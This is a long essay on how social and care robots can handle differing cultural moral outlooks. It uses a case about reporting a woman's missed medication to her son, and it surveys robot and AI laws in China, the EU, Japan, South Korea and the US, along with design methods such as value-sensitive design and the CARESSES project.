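In Ess's examples, people share a norm but act on it differently. People can also agree on what to do, but for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called a stable agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus. For example, if a robot explains on its first day exactly what it will report and to whom, a consequentialist can approve because people who feel deceived stop confiding in the robot, someone who believes in moral duties because deception is wrong, and a Buddhist because honesty is part of treating people with compassion.

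In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) sees signs of wide agreement in a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles. The principles come from governments, companies and other organisations in places including the European Union, Japan, China and Canada. Fairness, transparency, privacy and safety recur, although fairness may be based on equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. Younas concludes that cultures create ethical values together by engaging with one another, and that this avoids both imposing universal standards and splitting ethics into separate local systems.

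The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Younas points out that many of the documents refer to or echo others, which could mean real exchange or copying. Publishing a commitment to fairness also doesn't mean that a company agrees with others about what its robots should do.

Agreement on practice also lasts only as long as everyone's reasons support the same practice. People who want data protection because it helps online trade can back the same law as people who believe in an individual right to privacy. If a company finds a way to sell recordings from care robots without losing customers, only people who believe in a right to privacy still have a reason to object.

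Ess worries that an overlapping consensus may leave groups living side by side with little contact and only grudging tolerance. That is a poor ideal for a society, but it may be enough for a robot maker, which needs customers to accept its rules more than it needs them to understand each other.

### Human rights as a minimum

Many people would let robots follow local morality only within limits set by human rights. This works best for what the political theorist Michael Walzer called the "minimal universal code", which includes freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of violating these rights seldom admit it, and those that do seldom defend themselves by appealing to culture. People disagree more about other rights, though often about their priority rather than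 their content. The Thai writer Sulak Sivaraksa, for instance, explained that free speech in his country comes second to reverence for the king.

A minimum standard based on human rights could rule out a racist car, but it would be less useful for deciding what the robot should do about the tablets. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights attracts wide agreement because it is general, and that it gives no guidance when rights conflict. Her example is AI for medical diagnosis, which can save lives but needs private data to work. If developers cannot fully protect both patients' lives and their privacy, they need moral reasoning to decide how much of each to give up. The woman's tablets raise a similar conflict between her privacy and her health.

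Wong makes a different criticism in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). He argues that supporters of a human rights approach to AI have neglected cultural diversity, even though human rights theorists have long recognised its importance. As Coeckelbergh summarises the argument, Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, people interpret the same rights in conflicting ways, and cultures that emphasise the community may give individual rights less weight. Wong would keep the human rights approach, but he thinks it is incomplete without an account of culture, which it also needs for practical reasons. A later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), outlines some possible responses but leaves questions open.

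The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im likewise argued that every system of rights comes from some culture. This is true, but where a right was first stated does not determine who has it. Ess similarly says of his own Greek sources that Western origins alone do not make an idea imperialist. The origin of a right may matter more to whether people will defend it, because a right they can find in their own tradition has a legitimacy that one from outside may lack.

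Human rights also provide a reason to respect local culture. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point out that Article 27 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. Communities, including minorities and indigenous peoples, also have a right to preserve their heritage and pass it on. A robot that worked only in the majority's language and customs might therefore fail to respect human rights. These cultural rights have limits, because they must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and human dignity. The right to take part in a culture also doesn't oblige anyone to obey it, so the woman keeps her other rights when she belongs to one.

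*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI models, in which developers build base models that reflect universal values where possible, and countries, communities and organisations adapt them to local values. It also warns that safety rules can hide moral judgements. For example, a model may refuse to help build a bomb but help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. Whoever writes the universal minimum is judging which harms are serious enough to include, and people in some cultures will think the list is too short.

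### Culture as an excuse

Wong also worries that people will use cultural differences to excuse violations of important values. They may claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. A maker could use the first claim to justify sending recordings of the woman to its engineers, and a government could use the second to justify demanding copies.

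The claim that people in some cultures have no idea of privacy is false of China, Japan and Thailand, but an appeal to culture can be an excuse even when it rests on a true statement. Perhaps most people in the woman's country do welcome state intervention in health care. That would not show that they want the state to listen to her conversations, or that she has no right to object if they do. An appeal to culture is especially suspect when the people making it benefit from the practice and the people burdened by it have had no say.

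Outsiders also get cultures wrong, sometimes without anything to gain. According to Pölzler, Udo Di Fabio, who led the German commission on driverless cars, worried that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. But social credit in China is a collection of separate schemes, not a single score for every citizen. Translation can exaggerate differences too. In 2017 the Chinese government said it wanted China to become "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, and some English versions changed this to "the world's primary" centre.

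Clearing up such misunderstandings would leave some real disagreements about the individual, the family and the state, but it would at least keep makers from designing robots based on foreign newspapers' mistaken accounts of a culture. It might also show that two governments can accept the same rule for robots even though they would never agree on a theory of the state.

### Who may speak for a culture

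Governments often claim the authority to speak for their cultures. Li (2004), in *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, quotes a 1991 Chinese White Paper that places human rights "by and large within the sovereignty of each state". The Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma answered such arguments well by pointing out that the sovereign nation-state and human rights are both modern institutions. A government that embraces sovereignty as its own but rejects human rights as foreign is choosing the parts of modernity that suit the people in power.

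Another danger is that a state that decides what the local culture is can dismiss critics at home as tools of the West, according to the Carnegie Council's account of a workshop on human rights in East Asia. The participants, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, defined culture as "an ongoing, historically extended argument about the good of a community". If that is right, the government is one party to the argument, along with dissidents, minorities and elderly women, and no party can declare it over.

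A maker could try to bypass the government by asking people directly. The political scientist Donald Emmerson used survey data from 1990 in a similar way, and tentatively found that respondents in four Asian countries gave somewhat more priority to order and somewhat less to participation and freedom than Westerners did. But he acknowledged that some respondents might have hidden their views for fear of political trouble. Surveys are therefore least reliable in the countries where a maker has most reason to doubt the government's account. Other participants in the workshop objected that respondents had to rank goods they might want together. Someone who cannot afford food, for example, may need free speech to complain about prices.

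Coeckelbergh would prefer people from different cultures to find common ground through continuing dialogue, without deciding beforehand what they must agree on. But he doubts this can succeed while nationalist governments withdraw from international institutions and treat other societies as enemies. As a fallback, he suggests states could agree on a few rules out of self-interest, because all would be worse off without any. Such rules might restrain dangerous uses of AI, but governments would have little selfish reason to include the woman's right to keep a secret from her son.

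### Three difficult cases

Three variations on the medication case show how these positions differ in practice.

- **A minority.** The woman belongs to the 10% minority in the earlier example. Most people in the country want the robot to tell her son, but most of the minority do not.
- **Two cultures.** She lives in a country where parents decide what their children hear about their health. Her son uses the robot through an app in a country where children expect to know.
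- **A government.** A health ministry announces that illness is a community matter in the national culture, and orders care robots to report missed doses to its local office. It has not asked the public.

| Position | A minority | Two cultures | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relativism | Depends on which group counts as the culture | Each culture's answer is right by its own standards | Report only if most people think it right |
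| Self-government | The country decides, unless the minority has a right to govern itself | Her country has the stronger claim, since the robot works there | Obey only if the public can hold the ministry to account |
| Respect for persons | Follow her wishes | Follow her wishes unless his claim is strong | Keep her secret unless there is a strong reason not to |
| Public acceptance | Probably follow the larger market | Probably please the son, who pays | Obey, or lose the market |
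| Pros hen pluralism | Both practices may interpret privacy reasonably | The same, so the robot still has to choose | Ask whether reporting can count as any form of privacy |
| Agreement on practice | Use a rule both groups accept, such as explaining all reports in advance | The same, if mother and son both accept it | No answer if the ministry refuses to compromise |
| Human rights minimum | Protect her privacy and her part in the minority's culture | Set limits, but leave much open | Demand a justification for the intrusion |

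Relativism handles the ministry's case better than one might expect, because an official's statement about the culture has no authority unless people actually hold the belief. It handles the mother and son's case less well. Pölzler would apply the morality of the society where the machine operates, because people there are most strongly affected. This is a sensible rule, but it assumes that those most affected should decide, and that principle would have to hold in both cultures to settle the dispute.

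If a maker compromised by having the robot tell the son after a week, the robot would break the woman's confidence and still leave him uninformed while she was in most danger of a stroke that he might have helped to prevent. *Justice After Identity* warns that one moderate answer can hide the fact that people's judgements form separate clusters, based on incompatible values.

The minority case is harder if the figures are reversed, so that most of the minority want the son to know and the woman does not. A robot that made an exception for the minority's culture would then reveal her secret in the name of protecting her community. Respect for persons avoids this mistake because it puts her own wishes first. A human rights minimum can also protect her, as long as it gives rights to her as an individual and not only to the minority as a group.

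In the government case, a maker might conclude that the order is wrong and still be unable to sell a robot that disobeys it. The maker could remove the function that records missed doses, leaving the robot nothing to report, but the woman would lose a safeguard she might have wanted. Otherwise, the maker would have to obey the order, challenge it or stay out of the country.

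## What laws and standards already require in different countries

Governments have begun to tell makers how social robots should treat people, although the ministry's order to report missed doses is an invented example. Some government texts are binding on makers and others are only advisory. The table lists the main ones that affect a home-care robot.

| Place | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China | Personal Information Protection Law | In force since 1 November 2021 |
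| China | Interim measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| China | Ethics guidelines for intelligent robots | Advice, issued 30 November 2026 |
| China | Ethics standard for humanoid robots | Planned, not in force |
| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| European Union | AI Act | Applies in part, in full from 2 August 2028 |
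| European Union | Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Japan | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | In force since 2005, with major changes in 2022 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since 1 September 2025, without penalties |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | In force since 2011 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
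| United States | Washington State's My Health My Data Act | In force for most companies since 31 March 2024 |
| United States | New York's law on AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| United States | California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### China's guidelines of 30 November 2026

A subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee drafted the guidelines, and the science ministry issued them. 谷 (2026) reports in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* that they are for research bodies and researchers to consult. They may still have some force in practice, because a committee reviewing the ethics of AI research could easily use them as its checklist. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* separate measures, in force since 2 April 2026, that set procedures for these reviews.

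According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a prominent mark showing what they are and should not imitate people in ways that could mislead anyone. People should be able to pause, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary. For robots that keep people company over a long period, 温's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) adds that developers should assess whether users may become attached or dependent and find it hard to leave. Developers should also build in a way to end both the conversation and the relationship, and should not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

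That last rule covers only effects the maker intends, but a robot can have the same effect unintentionally. A team that trains its robot to cheer up lonely people may find that the version that does this best is also the one those people can't do without. The duty to assess attachment would help if the team acts on what it finds.

Robots that keep learning after they leave the factory need further safeguards, including a clear boundary between what the robot may decide and what a person must confirm. 刘 (2026) reports in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* that developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major update, a new function or a change of setting. An update that let the woman's robot contact her relatives would presumably require a new assessment.

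Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Liu that people can often reverse a software mistake, while a robot's mistake may be a physical act that nobody can undo. He was thinking of robots that move and lift, but telling the son can't be undone either.

### The planned standard for humanoids

The industry ministry's planned standard would be stricter because it would be mandatory. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the ministry announced the plan on 2 December 2026 and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. The comments concern the plan to write the standard, so drafting, further consultation and approval are still to come, and the details may change.

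As described so far, the standard would require a humanoid robot to:

- tell people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact;
- have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode;
- limit excessive emotional companionship and not lead users into emotional dependence;
- obtain informed consent for data, protect people automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data on time;
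- carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

A mandatory standard being drafted in China would require a humanoid robot's data to be permanently destroyed when its owner scraps it. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, notes that the standard is one of nine planned for humanoids and that the makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it.

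Much will depend on how the rules define "intimate contact" and "excessive" companionship. If intimate contact includes lifting and washing, a care robot would have to ask before it picked the woman up from the bathroom floor, and the drafters would need an exception for someone who is unconscious. Excessive companionship needs a threshold, but six hours of conversation a day might be too much for a teenager and still comfort a widower who cannot leave his flat. The person most attached to a robot is the least likely to press the switch, and the published outline does not specify whether a relative may press it for them.

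China's Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, but it leaves the technical requirements for exports to the contract with the buyer. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore be required to fit the switch to robots sold in China but be free to leave it out of the same model sold in the United States.

### The European Union's moving dates

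The European Union already has binding rules on AI, but it recently postponed some of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force later that month. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for "high-risk" uses listed in the act itself will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards they owed.

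The date on which the EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply has not changed. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, gives it as 20 January 2027, with no transition period. A robot placed on the market on 19 January can comply with the older Machinery Directive, but an identical one placed on the market the next day has to comply with the new regulation.

The omnibus also changed which law covers AI in machines. According to a recital quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation at once might lead to overlaps. The safety requirements for such AI will therefore go into the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission may amend for this purpose (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026).

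The Commission has until August 2028 to do this. In Ståhl and Romani (2026), *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two trade unionists object that workers face uncertainty until then. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Makers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The same gap in AI-specific rules affects a care robot that relies on AI to stop its arm when someone steps in the way, although machinery law already requires a machine to be safe whatever controls it.

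### Telling people that they face a machine

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, makers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The omnibus did not postpone this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). South Korea requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, or AI in a "high-impact" field such as health care. California requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Japan has no such general legal duty, but the government's voluntary guidelines for business ask companies to tell people when they are using AI.

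The European duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI may be trivial for a robot with wheels and a plastic face, because it doesn't apply where this is obvious. The duty matters more for a robot with artificial skin, or for a user with dementia who mistakes the robot's voice for her sister's. Under the AI Act's recitals, makers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so it may not be enough that her son can easily tell it is an AI.

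The woman would not learn from any of these notices that the robot reports to her son. She may not know this, and it is what she most needs to know. She already knows that a robot is reminding her about her tablets.

### Emotional attachment

The five places differ most over attachment. China already regulates services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists duties that include measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The rules cover services rather than robots, but they would probably apply to a companion robot whose conversation runs on such a service.

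董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would also consider people's mental condition, which seems right because a depressed man of 40 may be easier to manipulate than a sociable woman of 82.

The European Union does not limit attachment itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among the practices banned since February 2025. Chinese developers who follow the new guidelines should not design a robot that pleads with its owner every evening not to switch it off, because the pleading makes leaving harder. In the EU, that design would be illegal only if it distorted the owner's behaviour enough to cause significant harm, or was likely to. The CNRS Ethics Committee's *The Phenomenon of Attachment to 'Social'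 Robots* (2024) warns French researchers to be vigilant about attachment, but it has no legal force.

California and New York require operators of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Neither Japan's AI Promotion Act nor South Korea's AI Basic Act limits how attached a person may become to an AI.

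### Data gathered at home

In the medication case, a European company that sent the report despite the woman's refusal would probably be breaking data protection law. A record of skipped blood-pressure tablets is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. If the report passes through the maker's servers, the company normally needs her explicit consent. There is an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, but it applies only when that person is unable to consent, and she is able to.

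Because the son paid for the robot, he has a slightly stronger claim to its data under another European law, the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. The owner of a connected product can ask for the data it generates. But if the data are about someone else, the company may hand them over only if the GDPR allows it, which again depends on the mother's consent.

China, Japan and South Korea also give health information special protection and generally require the person's consent. Chinese law requires separate consent for sensitive information, so one signature on a long contract would not be enough. All of these laws make exceptions, for instance in emergencies. They are aimed at organisations, so they don't cover a son who sees the full pill box on a visit and tells his sister about it.

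The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it would not normally cover a robot that the son bought in a shop. In Washington State, the company would need the woman's consent to share her health data, unless sharing it was necessary for a service she had asked for. In many other states, her protection would depend heavily on what the company had promised, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices.

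### Human power to stop the robot

European machinery law generally requires an emergency stop, with some exceptions. The AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it. A companion robot could count as high-risk even if it is physically harmless, because the Commission includes emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) describes UBTech's U1, a lifelike companion robot that recognises more than 20 emotions. If the U1 infers emotions from faces or voices, it would probably need to meet the European rules for high-risk AI from December 2027.

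South Korea requires human oversight of high-impact AI, though a robot that only gives reminders may not count as high-impact. Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidelines and safety standards for robots in the home. The United States has no general federal rule that a home robot must have a stop control, but product-liability lawsuits and the threat of a recall give makers a reason to fit one.

A stop control protects people from a robot's movements much better than from its messages. By the time the woman realises what the robot is doing, her son may already be reading the report. To prevent this, she would need the confirmation point that the Chinese guidelines recommend for highly autonomous robots to come before the message is sent, and she would need the right to confirm it herself.

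### What international texts ask about culture and values

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is the broadest of the international texts, but it is not binding. It recommends that states respect diversity and not let AI narrow people's choice of beliefs and ways of life. It also recommends that they study how robots affect relationships between people, particularly in the care of older people, and ensure that users can tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine and can refuse to deal with the machine. It gives no guidance for cases where respecting a family's way of life would mean having a robot report on a grandmother.

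ISO 13482, an international safety standard published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry someone. It requires makers to identify hazards such as collisions, falls and unexpected movements, and to reduce the risks. It counts mental stress as a hazard, but has no procedure for checking whether the causes of stress vary between cultures. Sárosi's 2025 review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that safety standards lag behind the technology, and that researchers have studied physical safety far more than social and ethical questions.

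BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, extends the idea of a hazard to include ethical hazards, meaning anything that could harm people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. Its examples include deception, over-dependence on robots and a lack of respect for cultural diversity, and it suggests programming robots to be aware of cultural norms. The guide at least prompts designers to consider culture, but treating culture as a hazard to reduce works better for insults than for the medication case, where following one family member's norm means breaking another's.

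IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process in which designers study the setting where people will use a system and ask those affected which values are at stake. They use consequentialist, duty-based and virtue ethics to find values they might have missed, and can add ethical traditions from the region. They then rank the values and turn them into requirements that engineers can check. Because the standard leaves the ranking to each team, a team in Bangkok and another in Berlin could both comply and build robots that behave differently, as could two teams in Berlin.

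### The same rule for different reasons

Most of these governments want people to know when they are dealing with a machine, but they justify their rules differently. The European Commission presents the AI Act as a way to help Europeans trust AI. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists the aims of China's interim measures as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. China's science ministry included harmony alongside fairness, justice and safety in its earlier AI norms, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (科技部, 2021).

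The contrast between a Europe that protects individuals and a China that protects society fits the guidelines of November 2026 badly. The guidelines' first principle includes human dignity and people's freedom to make their own decisions. Gao Xuesong, one of the experts whom 刘 interviewed, defended the identity mark by saying that people can choose how to deal with a robot only if they know it is one, a reason a European lawyer could also have given.

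The reason for requiring a notice matters most when someone asks for an exception. Suppose a widow tells her robot that she knows it is a machine and asks it to stop reminding her. She should be able to waive the notice if it exists to protect her choice, but her permission isn't enough if it exists to keep society from drifting into dependence on machines. The European rule would let the robot stop once she was properly informed, but the planned Chinese standard apparently would not, because it requires the notice for as long as the robot is on.

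### When one robot is not enough

A maker can often meet several countries' requirements by following the strictest rule everywhere. A robot with a permanent identity mark, a stop button and an off switch for its emotional mode would be legal in places that require none of them. The maker may still prefer to sell local versions, because a constant reminder that may soon be compulsory in Shanghai could irritate customers in Madrid.

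This strategy fails when a function is legal in one place but banned in another. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A teaching robot that adjusts its lessons to the feelings it reads in pupils' faces would need a European version without that function, even if the school, the parents and the pupils all liked it.

Robot makers also need local arrangements for storing data. China requires companies to use approved routes to send many kinds of personal data abroad, and the European Union restricts transfers to countries, including China, whose data protection it hasn't recognised as adequate. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had access to European users' data. A Shenzhen company whose engineers remotely steer a humanoid robot through a difficult task in a Belgian bedroom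 could face the same problem. It may need separate servers and a support team in Europe, although the robot itself would look and behave the same.

A third conflict may arise over how long data is kept. Makers of high-risk AI in Europe will have to keep system logs under their control for at least six months. China's planned standard would set time limits for deleting data. If it required some of the same records to be deleted within 30 days, no single setting could satisfy both.

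### Whether a country's law expresses its people's morality

A maker has to study the law of every market anyway, and it can learn something about local morality from doing so. Legislators in democracies answer to voters, and California passed its law on companion chatbots after bereaved parents had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Laws can also shape what people expect, so people who have lived with consent forms for years may start to resent a company that doesn't ask for consent.

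But these rules don't necessarily reflect what the Chinese public wants. An expert subcommittee wrote the guidelines, companies that sell humanoids are helping to draft the planned standard, and the public had a week to comment on the plan. According to China Daily, UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders for the U1 by July 2026, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. These orders don't prove that the public opposes the limits, because people can buy a companion robot and still want the law to stop its maker from exploiting them. But they do show that a foreign maker could not have inferred from the ministry's plan that Chinese customers dislike affectionate robots. The government's own position is mixed, since 董 and 汪 quote a 2025 government policy that calls for faster development of AI companions.

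European law also shows that laws can be a poor guide to people's moral views. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from one part of the AI Act to another because of overlapping paperwork, not because moral views had changed. Germany's road traffic law includes its commission's ban on ranking crash victims by personal features, although Moral Machine players generally preferred to spare the young. The AI Act also covers 27 countries, so it cannot reflect any moral differences between Finns and Greeks.

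A maker also can't conclude much about people's values from laws that agree. Data-protection laws in Europe, China and Japan would all normally require the company to ask the mother, even where many families think a parent's health is everyone's concern. Trade partly explains why the laws are similar. The European Union recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019 and South Korea's in 2021, which makes it easier for companies to send personal data from Europe to those countries. A government may want that for its exporters whatever its citizens think about a family's role in a parent's health.

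A missing law is even weaker evidence. The lack of a federal privacy law in the United States may reflect lobbying, or disputes between Congress and the states, as much as American indifference to privacy. A company that took the gap as permission to send the woman's secrets to her son might act legally in some states and still leave its customers there feeling betrayed.

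## Ways to design a robot for several moral outlooks

If the law allows a robot to tell the son about the tablets but doesn't require it, someone has to decide whether the robot should. The maker can choose one rule for all its customers or a separate rule for each country. It can also leave the decision to each household, or set some requirements for everyone and let households choose the rest.

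### Four strategies

| Strategy | Who decides | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy everywhere | The maker | Easy to test and predict | Imposes one outlook on every customer |
| Local defaults | The maker, a distributor or an institution such as a care home | Suits most people in a place without any effort from them | Misjudges people who differ from their neighbours |
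| User settings | The person using or affected by the robot | Can suit each household | The wrong person may choose, or someone may choose badly |
| A shared floor with choices above it | The maker sets the floor, and institutions and users choose the rest | Protects everyone but leaves room for differences | People disagree about what belongs in the floor |

If all robots follow the same policy, nobody has to guess a customer's culture, and a woman who moves from Bangkok to Berlin keeps a robot whose behaviour she knows. But the policy will reflect the outlook of the people who write it. If they consider health a private matter, the robot will hide a grandmother's illness from her children even in families that see it differently, and those families may never learn that someone chose this behaviour.

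A local default is how a robot behaves in a country or institution unless people there change it. Many people never change a default, so whoever picks it often decides how the robot behaves. Good defaults can also take a lot of work to write. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car's rulebook to one place would take nearly 200 ranked rules and a nationwide consultation.

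Letting users choose a robot's settings means designers don't have to guess what a group wants, but it only works if users are able and willing to choose. A tired 82-year-old may accept whatever the installer suggests. Users can also choose settings that harm others, as when a care-home resident tells a shared robot to serve residents of his own religion first. In a railway station, most of the people a robot affects are passing by and have no chance to choose its settings.

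A shared set of minimum rules would rule out the resident's instruction. It might also require every robot to report truthfully and to call for help if someone is unconscious. Whether the robot tells relatives about missed tablets could then be a user setting with a local default. Too many shared rules would bring the maker back to one policy everywhere, but too few would let people set a robot to spy on their parents.

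### Value-sensitive design and its list of values

All of these strategies require designers to find out which values are at stake. The best-known method is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues in the United States began developing in the 1990s. It consists of three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the product changes.

In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the robot will affect. Direct stakeholders use it, as the woman does. Indirect stakeholders, such as a friend whose voice the robot records during a visit, are affected by it without using it. The designers then define the values involved and look for conflicts. For "privacy", they would have to say which kind they mean, such as secrecy or solitude.

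In the empirical investigation, designers study what people want and do. They might interview older people and their children separately about what a robot should do after three missed doses. They could then lend robots to some of the families and see whether parents who had agreed to reports still wanted them after the first one.

In the technical investigation, designers examine how features help or hinder the values. A robot that reports every missed dose to an app gives the son access before anyone has discussed it. If the robot stores the record only in its own memory, someone has to ask the woman for it. A new feature may also bring in new stakeholders, such as a doctor who reads the record, in which case the designers go back to the conceptual stage.

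Friedman and her colleagues also published a list of values that often matter in design, including welfare, privacy, autonomy, informed consent, trust and courtesy. They held that some values are universal, although cultures put them into practice differently. In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected that designers who start from a list will tend to find the values on it and miss others. They wanted designers to start with what people say about their own lives. In 2012 Michael Muller and Alan Borning, who had helped to develop the method, argued that the method should not require a commitment to universal values, and that researchers should be open about their own position.

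The critics have a point, because the list does not mention filial duty, face or family harmony. A designer who relied on it would ask for the woman's consent, but might not ask whether a report would shame her son in front of his relatives. Defenders can reply that the list is only a starting point and that good interviews would reveal what it leaves out. Whether the values are universal matters less to a robot maker than either side implies, because people who share a value can still apply it differently. The method helps designers find conflicts, but it does not rank the values.

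### Newer tools and participatory design

Abbo and colleagues turned their review of research on social robots into the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that helps designers identify relevant values and find publications about each one. Two focus groups of technology ethicists checked the list of values, and the team piloted the tool. In an early version of the list, "empowerment" included access to the robot's data for users "or others", while "privacy" included consent. A report sent to a user's son without the user's consent could therefore count as both empowering and a breach of privacy. The tool can alert a designer to both values. But the researchers it draws on all worked in North America or Western Europe, so a team in Bangkok should expect gaps.

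*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) sorts 48 topics by phase (before, during and after deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people who meet it or the public site. The researchers based the checklist on their own deployments in North America and Europe, and revised it after interviewing six others. Much of it is practical. For example, small wheels that work on a museum's marble floor will fail on cobbles. Teams can edit the checklist, so a team working in another region could add local concerns, such as whether the robot may enter a place of worship.

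Designers can also use participatory design, in which people help make the decisions instead of only being consulted. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (Wen and Williams, 2022) suggests it as a way to learn which norms a community would follow in different situations. In the medication case, older people, their children and care workers could draft the rule for reports together and test it on a prototype. They might think of an option that no questionnaire would have offered, such as telling the friend next door.

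However, a dozen people in a workshop cannot represent a country, and a mother may not say much about secrets in front of her son. Wen and Williams also point out that people from the same culture can hold different moral beliefs because they have lived different lives. They think a robot would need to determine when to look for common ground and when to leave differences alone, which they describe as an open challenge.

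### How CARESSES represented culture

The most developed attempt to combine local defaults with adjustment to individuals was CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) complained that assistive robots were designed only around what to do, and did it the same way for everyone. They wanted robots to adapt how they provided a service. In one scenario, a robot asks a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot woman in Britain whether she prefers to be called Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address. In another, a robot avoids asking a Japanese woman direct questions.

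Specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, wrote the scenarios and drew guidelines from them. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) includes the guideline that the robot should ask permission before entering anyone's bedroom. This rule works like part of a minimum standard for all cultures. Other defaults depend on the resident's culture. To nod, for example, the robot should move its head from side to side with Indian residents and up and down with English ones.

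The team stored its cultural knowledge in three layers:

- **Concepts.** The first layer holds foods, greetings, habits and other concepts from all the cultures covered, whoever the user is.
- **Culture.** The second estimates how likely each concept is to apply to a member of a particular culture.
- **Person.** The third records what the robot has learned about this user.

Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, use five levels, from very low (0.05) to very high (0.7), for how likely a cultural assumption is to hold for a given person. Even at the highest level, the assumption would be wrong for about three people in ten. Experts supplied many of the estimates because precise statistics are hard to find. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) explains that concepts irrelevant to a culture stay in the system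 with a probability at or near zero, which can rise later. For example, an older Englishwoman probably doesn't sleep on a tatami mat, but if she does, a robot that sees her lying on the floor may not need to call for help.

The robot starts with the estimates for the culture the user says she identifies with, and then asks questions. In an example from *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021), the robot first assumes that an English user would rather talk about tea than coffee, and that an Italian would prefer coffee. If the English user says she can't stand tea, the robot records this in her personal layer and follows it from then on.

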